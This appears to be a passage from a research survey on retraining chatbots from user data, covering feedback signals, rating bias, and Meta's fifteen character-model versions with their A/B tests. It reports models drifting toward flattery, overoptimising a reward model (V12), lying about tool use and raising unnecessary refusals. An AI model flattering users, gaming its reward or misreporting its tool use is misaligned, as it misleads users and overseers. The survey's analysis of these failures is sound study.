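Models rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each standard test. Coding agents are harder to replay because they run commands, which an unreleased model can't safely do on live systems. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools. When that model was given the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer distinguish real sessions from simulated ones.

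Replaying user prompts lets a developer test each round's candidate model on what people currently ask, but the replay ends after one answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. It can also miss rare failures, since a sample of one million conversations probably won't include a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. So if complaints fall in the month after a new release, the retraining may not be the reason.

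Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates of misbehaviour by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about the use of tools. WildChat conversations are mostly short and rarely involve the model working as an agent.

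### Feedback that users type

Users often react to an answer in their next message instead of clicking a button. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, extracted more than 170,000 such reactions from chat logs and trained models on them. They sorted the reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, explaining how to correct it, and asking for missing information.

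Users in WildChat's longer conversations often type feedback, and it is mostly negative. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in these conversations. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% asked again with some feedback, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.3% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages gave feedback to get a better answer.

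Feedback is also hard to extract automatically. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and largely agreed on which messages contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini found only 27% of the feedback with the instructions from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 study, and 36% with better instructions. Of the messages it flagged with the better instructions, 61% contained feedback. At least 61% of all the labelled messages contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have been at least as precise.

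Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Users in the Chatbot Arena data often praised a model for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewards every praised answer would also reward some that comply with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make good training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned small models on 20,000 of these conversations. With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised Vicuna 7B's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. It lowered the model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users.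 One explanation they suggest is that WildBench prompts already state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the fault lies mainly with the judges. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, fixed it in 53% and 26%. For the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers then had a stronger model compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. It chose the one that fixed the problem in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's, though it could also declare a tie.

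The finding is more reliable for answers into which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors, because human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the error (a kappa of 0.81). On real conversations the agreement was weak (0.24), so the percentages above are uncertain.

The two groups also measured different things. A complaint helps a model satisfy the person who made it, but may not help with the next person who types the same prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training the model to apply that correction to every pasta request would be a mistake. They used a model to sort the feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

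### Rewriting answers and learning each user's preferences

Jin and colleagues make use of such differences between users. They had a model summarise each WildChat user's past conversations as a "persona", a short description of what that person likes. Among 5,000 users, 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24% answers for beginners. Half seemed to prefer long answers and 36% short ones, so a reward model that gives an answer the same score for every user cannot fit both groups.

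They tried two methods, both starting from Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model rewrote an answer using the user's follow-up message, and the rewrite and the original became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. The second method works even when the user never replied. The model wrote 64 answers to a prompt, an existing reward model scored them given the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.

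Both methods then used direct preference optimisation, with the persona p added to the prompt x. The loss for a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p))]).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β times a log-ratio in place of each reward model score. Because p appears throughout the loss, the policy can learn to give a short answer to one user and a long answer to another.

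Each method had a baseline without the information from users. In the baseline for the rewrites, the model wrote new answers without seeing the old answer or the follow-up. In the baseline for the second method, the reward model scored answers without a persona. The researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users, and OpenAI's o3 model compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of Llama won.

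| Training | Fits the user's preferences | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with personas | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the gain came without feedback. Rewriting from scratch added 13.8 points, and the follow-ups added 5.7 more. When the model also saw a persona while answering, the version trained on guided rewrites reached 54.9%, against 47.3% for the one trained on rewrites from scratch. Ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the two new models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they did not compare the new models with the baselines. On AlpacaEval 2, which involves no particular user, personas made almost no difference (77.9%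 against 77.0%).

In a separate test, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users relied on existing error labels written by people, so they were more reliable than most real users would be.

Filtering mattered most. The researchers used users' messages to guide rewrites of the model's answers, dropped any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, and then applied a second filter for general quality. The rewrites gained more than 20 points on the overall measure with these filters, but only 2.5 without them. Variety also helped, as data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten.

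To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' side of each conversation and replaced the chatbot's side with new replies from Llama. A user who asked for more statistics was therefore reacting to ChatGPT's original answer, and the complaint may not fit Llama's replacement. The experiment also used a fixed set of old conversations, so it does not test a full outer loop, which Jin and colleagues expect would bring major further gains.

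### Whether approval tracks benefit

Even a complete and accurate record of users' opinions would make poor training labels if people approved of answers that harmed them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in about 560,000 Claude conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of harm.

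Users were much less likely to give a positive rating when the conversation showed that they had actually acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and many of these users expressed regret. But they were more likely than average to give a positive rating when the conversation showed that they had adopted a false belief. Thumbs-down clicks may therefore alert a developer to harm that users notice, but users who have just accepted a false belief have no reason to complain about it.

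The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Time may also explain part of the difference, since the published comparison pools all the months. The monthly share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while conversations with disempowerment potential became more common. More of these conversations therefore came from months when users rated everything more highly, which would raise their average rating even if nobody preferred them. Sharma and colleagues did find the same pattern in every topic area, so differences between topics cannot explain it.

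Randomised trials can measure benefit more directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained chatbot use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, which were chosen because they encouraged disempowering answers. Picking the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The reward model thus did not show the strong preference for disempowering answers that users' ratings suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

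The grader in this test was noisy, and some of what it flagged was mild. In one example, a parent asks whether to give in to a toddler's tantrum over television. Both answers advise holding firm, but one also reminds the parent that they know their child best. The grader classified only the more directive answer as disempowering. The reward model scored that answer higher, 1.25 against 0.56, and many parents would probably prefer it too.

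### Who rates, and who stays silent

Very few users leave feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 0.6% of its answers, in about 2% of conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with users 10 to 30 times as likely to give feedback on some topics as on others. Love reactions, which Meta later used as a training signal, are even rarer.

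People who rate answers differ from people who don't, and for a product with millions of users this is a bigger problem than low numbers. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) points out that satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons more often than neutral ones. As an invented example, suppose 80% of 10,000 users are happy with an answer and the rest are unhappy, and 1% of happy users and 5% of unhappy users click. The developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44%. Adding more users would not change that rate.

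Statisticians can correct part of this bias by weighting topics. If q_c is the approval rate on topic c, and π_c is that topic's share of all conversations, the corrected estimate is

Q = Σ π_c · q_c.

This stops a topic from counting too heavily just because its users click more. It doesn't help when unhappy users click more than happy ones within the same topic, as in the example. Correcting for that requires knowing how much more often unhappy users click, which can't be determined from the clicks alone. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* studied the problem with simulated data, so the true approval rate was known. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

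The design of the feedback buttons also affects which problems developers hear about. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. But in more serious scenarios, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked instead for a way to report the problem or contact support, because they assumed the thumbs were only for voting. Training data from the buttons may therefore under-represent the worst failures. Meta found other biases in its own thumbs-up data.

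Developers can try to learn from the behaviour of users who leave no feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) examined behaviour such as mouse and eye movements and found that it varied widely between people and depended strongly on the length of the answer. A user may spend a long time on an answer because it is absorbing or only because it is long. A user who closes the window after one answer may have got what they needed or given up.

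Without further assumptions, a developer can learn almost nothing from the logs about how satisfied users are when they leave no rating. Suppose users rate 2% of conversations and 80% of those ratings are positive. The true approval rate could be anywhere from 1.6%, if users disliked every unrated conversation, to 99.6%, if they liked them all. A developer can narrow this range by asking a random sample of users for their opinion, but some will ignore the request and others will find it annoying, which introduces another bias. Even if everyone answered, their answers would cover only the responses they saw, so the developer would still have to give some users a different model to find out whether they prefer it.

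## Meta's fifteen rounds of retraining for its character chatbots

Meta ran this kind of comparison on every version of its character chatbots released after their public launch on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in July 2024. Each chatbot plays a persona, and users can create their own. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie and colleagues at Meta, describes the fifteen versions of the underlying language model, V1 to V15, built between January 2024 and April 2025. It is the fullest public record of the outer loop, with release dates, reward-model scores and live experiments for a single product, and it covers a version that failed.

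Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat with the characters. Developers can't train on engagement directly, because they can only observe it after they release a model. Nie and colleagues compare the reward model to a map of a hill that is reliable only near the climber. So in each round, the team makes a small update with reinforcement learning, releases the new model, measures engagement and retrains the reward model on fresh data. New versions came out about every four weeks.

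### One round, step by step

Each round starts with recent conversations. Meta samples its user traffic and passes it through safety classifiers and privacy filters, which use rules and models to look for high-risk identifiers. Nie and colleagues write that these filters keep identifying information away from annotators and out of the training data. However, Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contract workers who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations saw names, phone numbers and email addresses, though these workers may have worked on other projects. Meta also collects internal traffic, in which staff and specialists chat with the characters and mildly provoke them.

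Annotators judge replies in two settings. In static chats, they compare possible replies to the last message of a fixed conversation. In interactive chats, they hold the conversation themselves and choose between two replies at every turn. They mainly judge how engaging a reply is, but they also flag replies that break the character's instructions, and rewrite some of them.

The team trains two kinds of reward model on these judgements. A pointwise model scores one reply at a time, while a pairwise model evaluates two replies together. Separate user-signal models predict whether a user will continue the conversation or click thumbs-up.

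The team next uses rejection sampling. For each prompt, it generates replies with the most suitable of several candidate models and keeps the best one only if its score meets a fixed threshold. Some candidates have 405 billion parameters. Meta serves users only 70-billion-parameter models, which are cheaper to run, but it can train these on the larger models' replies. The team rebuilds the rejection-sampling dataset for each version from the latest traffic.

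The fixed threshold is questionable, because scores from preference-trained reward models are not designed to be comparable between prompts. The team ran into this problem when it used low average scores to find difficult prompts. Longer conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. A fixed threshold would tend to discard the same conversations from the rejection-sampling data. The team now finds difficult prompts by looking for those whose replies vary most in score.

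Training has three stages. The first fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on the selected replies, together with safety data, examples of tool use, examples that address particular faults, and data from Llama's own post-training. The second applies direct preference optimisation to a small set of preference pairs to patch urgent safety and style problems. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the policy is given a fixed conversation history and writes only the next reply.

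For this third stage, the team used an online form of direct preference optimisation and later switched to a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO generates several replies to a prompt and reinforces each according to how its score compares with the group's average. If four replies score 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the average is 1.25, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. In an A/B test of two models with the same starting checkpoint and training data, the GRPO model produced 1.52% more engagement than the other on one of Meta's two measures.

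The team also computes the KL penalty against a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints, rather than the usual fixed reference model. Because this average follows the policy, a penalty of the same strength allows more drift over a whole run.

Before a release, the team compares the new model with its predecessor. Annotators see one reply from each model at every turn, and the conversation continues with one of the two, chosen at random, so that its history favours neither model. The reward models also compare the two models' replies to prompts kept out of training, and the new model's win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a reward model rates its reply higher. Other checks cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, unnecessary refusals, preachy language and emoji. The new model must also pass automated safety tests and a review by people who try to make it misbehave.

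### What the live tests measured

Each A/B test lasted a week and usually gave each version to 10% of the traffic. Meta used two measures of engagement:

breadth = average over all users of (days on which the user engaged / days in the test),

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all.

Someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7 to breadth. Depth counts activity such as messages sent. The lift is the percentage by which the new version's average exceeds the old version's.

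Depth can fall even if nobody engages less. Suppose 40 people send 800 messages in total, an average of 20. If a better model leads ten more people to try it and they send two messages each, the average drops to 16.4. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the people who choose to chat in each group may still differ. Depth is therefore easier to interpret when breadth has hardly changed.

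Before the launch, the team relied mostly on annotators, who preferred each version to its predecessor in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. These small gains accumulated, and the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7. Engagement also rose in small live tests of V2, V3 and V4, though the V4 result could easily have been due to chance.

The next table shows the eight versions that followed the launch, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The win rates come from the pointwise reward model.

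| Version and release date | Lift in breadth, % | Lift in depth, % | Win rate on user traffic, % | Win rate on internal traffic, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| V9, September 2024 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10, September 2024 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11, October 2024 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5 | 63.7 |
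| V12, November 2024 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| V13, January 2025 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| V14, February 2025 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15, March 2025 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as successes. Six improved at least one of the two measures by more than chance would explain, and four of those improved both. The largest gains, in V11, V13 and V14, were far too big to be due to chance.

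Retraining did not produce all of these gains. V9 let users request images, and Meta separately estimated that this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, which equals V9's entire lift. In V10 the characters began to create images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of that version's 2.1% lift. Users engaged more with these releases in the A/B tests, but a release can combine a new reward model with new features.

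Multiplying the eight lifts together would also not give a reliable estimate of the loop's total effect. Each test covered one week, when part of the appeal may have been novelty. A team that tests many training recipes and releases the most promising will tend to pick some that were lucky in their tests. Nie and colleagues show engagement rising steadily after the launch but acknowledge that the new models account for only part of the rise. Keeping a random group of users on V7 until April 2025 would have measured the total effect more directly.

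### The failure of V12

V12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, 70.7%, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On internal traffic, the reward model scored V12's replies higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues attribute these results to overoptimisation, in which V12 had become too closely fitted to the user traffic used to train its reward model.

The other seven releases make this diagnosis more plausible. Among them, a higher win rate on user traffic nearly always went with a larger gain in breadth, from V8, the lowest on both, to V14, the highest on both. Only V12, whose win rate was higher still, broke the pattern. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed the same rise and fall as policies moved further from their starting point. But Meta's team changed many things between versions, so V12 may have had other faults. The published results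 don't include a repeat of V12's training with fewer reinforcement learning steps, which would have tested the explanation.

Excessive emoji are another possible cause. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp increase in V11 and V12, which they corrected in later versions by changing the annotation guidelines and the data. But their table doesn't show this increase. It lists emoji in 16.7% of V12's replies, compared with 20.2% of V10's and 27.8% of V1's.

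Systems other than chatbots show similar gaps between reward and results. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly refined marketing emails. A reward model trained on separate data scored the emails 0.355 points above the original drafts after one refinement, but only 0.221 above them after two and 0.160 after three. The system's main reward model, however, still showed a small improvement at the second refinement. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), reinforcement learning raised some of a recommendation system's reward scores but did not significantly change the main engagement measures when real users tried the system.

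After V12, Meta's team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning sign.

Little evidence supports the 65% ceiling. V11 and V14 exceeded it on user traffic, with 66.5% and 68.1%, and produced the two largest gains in breadth. Had Meta applied the rule strictly to this measure from the start, it would have rejected its two best releases along with its worst. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limits. This is true on the pairwise reward model, which gave V14 64.0% and V12 66.8%, but not for V14's pointwise score. The pairwise difference between V14 and V12 is less than three points, which is weak support for a rule.

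The difference between the two kinds of traffic separates V12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for V14, the next largest. With only one failure to explain, though, it is easy to find a rule that fits in hindsight. This rule at least makes sense, because a policy that exploits the peculiarities of one set of conversations is less likely to score well on another.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

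Meta also tested four successive reward models on four batches of annotators' judgements. Each model had trained on all the data up to its date. The table gives the percentage of static-chat comparisons in which the pointwise reward model agreed with the annotators. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
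| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

The September model beat chance by 22.5 points on its own batch but by only 6 to 8 points on later ones. Its accuracy was lower in interactive chats, at 60.8% on its own batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on later ones, so within a month it could no longer predict which of two replies an annotator would prefer in those chats.

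The September model's accuracy fell on later batches because it was missing something specific to them. The December model scored 74.2% on the December batch, so those comparisons were no harder to predict than the September ones for a model trained on similar data. Bai and colleagues had also seen accuracy fall on later data at Anthropic, but there it fell because annotators were comparing better answers, which were harder to rank.

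The figures don't show what the September model was missing. New policies write different replies, but users' interests, the product and the annotators can also change from month to month. The model's accuracy dropped at once and then stayed about level, whereas it should have fallen steadily if the policies had drifted steadily away from the September data. This suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities, such as a particular set of models or annotators, and that part of a reward model's accuracy on its own batch comes from learning them.

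Accuracy on all the data rose from 65.2% to 74.6%, which Nie and colleagues present as evidence of steady improvement. Some of this rise comes from the test's design, because the September model had trained on data like only part of the combined test set, while the December model had trained on data like all of it. For example, if every reward model scored 73% on test batches like its training data and 57% on the rest, and all four batches were the same size, accuracy on the combined set would rise from 61% to 65%, 69% and 73%, even if no model judged new data better than its predecessor.

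Each model's accuracy on the next batch is a more demanding measure. The September model scored 57.2% on the October batch, the October model 55.7% on the November batch, and the November model 61.9% on the December batch. On interactive chats, they scored 50.3%, 51.0% and 54.6% respectively. Accuracy may be improving, but three results are too few to establish a trend. This measure is also closer to what reinforcement learning requires, because reinforcement learning produces replies that no annotator has yet seen.

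The table does show that adding new data did not make the reward models worse on older data. The December model was slightly better on the September batch than the September model had been. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged, which prevented later labels from contradicting earlier ones. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations of pooled data, the judge's standards never changed, whereas Meta had to keep its human judges consistent.

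Disagreement among annotators also limits what these percentages can show. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training raised a pointwise reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed, but left it at 59.0% when the test used a randomly chosen annotator's label. For training, the random labels worked as well as the unanimous ones, because errors in different directions tend to cancel over many examples. A developer with a limited budget might therefore pay for one opinion on each training pair and several on each test pair. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for tasks that depend on factual accuracy.

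### Fresh prompts and inherited habits

The clearest evidence for repeating the loop comes from an experiment in which Meta's team trained the same checkpoint twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from earlier models' traffic. In an A/B test, the version trained on the latest model's prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Nie and colleagues call these differences significant but don't give confidence intervals.

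This isolates the value of recent user prompts better than comparing two releases, which may differ in dozens of ways, but it doesn't explain why recent prompts work better. Each prompt in this system includes the earlier conversation, half of which was written by the model deployed at the time. Old prompts therefore train the policy to continue conversations in an older model's style, which it will rarely need to do once deployed. They may also come from different users or involve characters who are no longer popular. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the users' messages from old conversations and having the current model rewrite the chatbot's replies.

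Another experiment suggests that the chatbot's earlier replies in a prompt also affect what the policy learns. Meta's team removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward model could not favour them, which is the usual explanation when a policy overuses emoji. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was copying and amplifying a habit from the conversation history, and they now clean the prompts as well as the reward model's data.

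The experiment rules out a reward model that responds to the emoji themselves, but the reward model may still score the excited wording that usually accompanies emoji higher, which could raise their number indirectly. Training on the same prompts with the emoji removed from the history would help show whether the increase comes from that preference or from the emoji in the history. In either case, correcting the reward model alone would not have solved the problem. Repeated rounds can make such habits persist, because a model that overuses emoji leaves them in its conversations, which become the next model's prompts.

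### Why the team did not use clicks as a direct reward

Meta's user-signal models seemed promising at first. In a small study, their predictions of whether users would continue or click thumbs-up correlated strongly with the reward model trained on annotators' judgements, and gave similar win rates. An earlier Meta experiment had even used Love reactions as a reward. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

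- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and click only when they get the final answer. A model that predicts clicks therefore prefers a long answer to a question.
- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common. The model learns to reward flattery.
- The proportion of positive reactions depends on the activity. It differs between romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so the model can predict clicks by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
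- A user who was already pleased is more likely to click. The model pays too much attention to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

The last two biases could do harm even with an algorithm like GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt. If a romantic conversation adds the same amount to every reply's score, the comparison cancels it out. But a policy could still raise its scores by steering the conversation toward whatever users like to rate, and a reward model that has learned mainly to recognise activities or moods is little help in ranking two replies.

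The team kept the user-signal models only to provide additional scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. This limits the damage they can do, because rejection sampling can only choose among replies that existing models write, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving toward whatever the score favours. Nie and colleagues cite V12's failure as a further reason for this decision, which they report kept win rates below 70%.

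A small study identified the biases, and the paper doesn't report how large any of them were. It also has no live comparison between a policy trained on clicks and one trained on annotators' judgements. The decision was sensible, but the paper doesn't show how much engagement Meta gained or lost by it.

### Faults that later rounds repaired, and skills that declined

The characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, or added unrequested English translations. The reward model also favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, so optimising harder for its scores would have made the problem worse. The team collected failures from live traffic for fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and gathered extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. Replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1% on a set of difficult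 cases.

The improvement was smaller on a broader measure. V13 replied in the right language to 62.1% of Hindi messages and V15 to 85.6%, so about one in seven still got a reply in the wrong language. For Spanish, the rate rose from 58.2% to 98.0%. Retraining was well suited to fixing this fault because anyone who reads Hindi can recognise it, so the new labels clearly favoured replies in the right language.

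Some other faults became rarer. The model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. Penalising long replies and changing the training loss reduced this by 57.8% in live traffic. The model also overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and removing stock phrases from the fine-tuning data and the prompts cut their use by 60%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as measured by an automated judge, fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, although the decline was smaller on a broader set of tests.

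On internal traffic, unnecessary refusals temporarily worsened, rising from 17.0% in V4 to 29.0% in V5 before falling to 14.6% by V15. On user traffic, the exact level is unclear because the paper's table shows a fall from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15, while its text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%.

Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting because such faults disappeared within a few versions. But this correction depends on someone measuring the fault and wanting to fix it. The benchmark results, given here as percentages of correct answers, include a counterexample.

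| Benchmark | Llama 70B | V2 | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

At launch, V7 was 17.5 points worse than Llama at competition mathematics and 19.4 points worse at short Python problems. The initial training for character chat probably caused most of the loss in mathematics. V2 was much worse than V7, and later rounds reduced the loss, closing more than half the gap between V2 and Llama. The Python score reached 70.0% in V8 and then dropped by 14 points over the next six versions. The team measured it for nearly every version, but Meta had little reason to fix it for the sake of engagement, because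 people rarely ask a fictional character to write Python.

### Engagement and users' welfare

More engagement may mean that people enjoy the characters more, or that they find it harder to stop using them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied this difference in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), using Llama 3.1 70B, the model on which Meta built its characters. They altered the model's internal activations so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly, for example by simulating emotions or sharing more about itself over time. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five variants, which the participant talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

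In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the relationship-seeking variants were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to the relationship-avoiding variants.

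Meta's one-week tests would cover the period when relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing. Counting the days on which people return also can't distinguish people who like the chatbot from people who have become attached to it while liking it less. However, the trial did not test Meta's characters, and its participants followed a fixed schedule, so it can't show how much they would have chatted by choice. It found no health benefit and no measurable harm to health from relationship-seeking behaviour.

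Meta's design includes some protection against these problems. The main reward came from annotators, who have no personal attachment to a character, and the team declined to use clicks as a direct reward partly because clicks favoured flattery. But the annotators' main task was to judge which reply was more engaging, and someone who does that faithfully may choose the reply that makes a lonely user want to stay. The published table also gives no human win rates after V7, so the evidence of overall quality during the period with the largest engagement gains comes mainly from reward models and automated tests. Nie and colleagues count a rise in positive sentiment, from 47.3% of replies in V1 to 63.0% in V8, as an improvement, but greater flattery could produce the same rise.

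A low rate of violations in safety checks is weak evidence of safety if the rules permit harmful conversations. In August 2025, Reuters reviewed Meta's internal standards for building and training its chatbots, which had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, removed those passages, calling them errors, and admitted that it had enforced its policies inconsistently, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters investigation. The company later limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity, and a spokesperson conceded that earlier guidelines had been inadequate, as The Decoder reported in *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). According to *CharacterFlywheel*, its safety standards came from Llama 3.1,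 so it is unclear how far the leaked rules governed these fifteen versions.

Developers can also raise engagement without improving any reply. Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots in AI Studio, its tool for creating characters, to send people unrequested follow-up messages to bring them back (SiliconANGLE, *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users*, 2025). If people answered these messages, breadth would rise even without better conversations.

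A developer can give safety priority over engagement when it decides which version to release. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar loop for Ash, a mental health chatbot. The loop repeatedly revises the chatbot's instructions instead of retraining the model. Clinicians review the candidate instructions, and the developer rejects any that make the chatbot less safe or more sycophantic in tests. Of the rest, it adopts the one that brings the most users back the next day, or keeps the current instructions if none does better. Meta also required its models to pass safety tests, but the main metrics Nie and colleagues list for its characters include emoji, preachiness and positive sentiment, and none measures sycophancy.

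## Live A/B tests of training on user reactions

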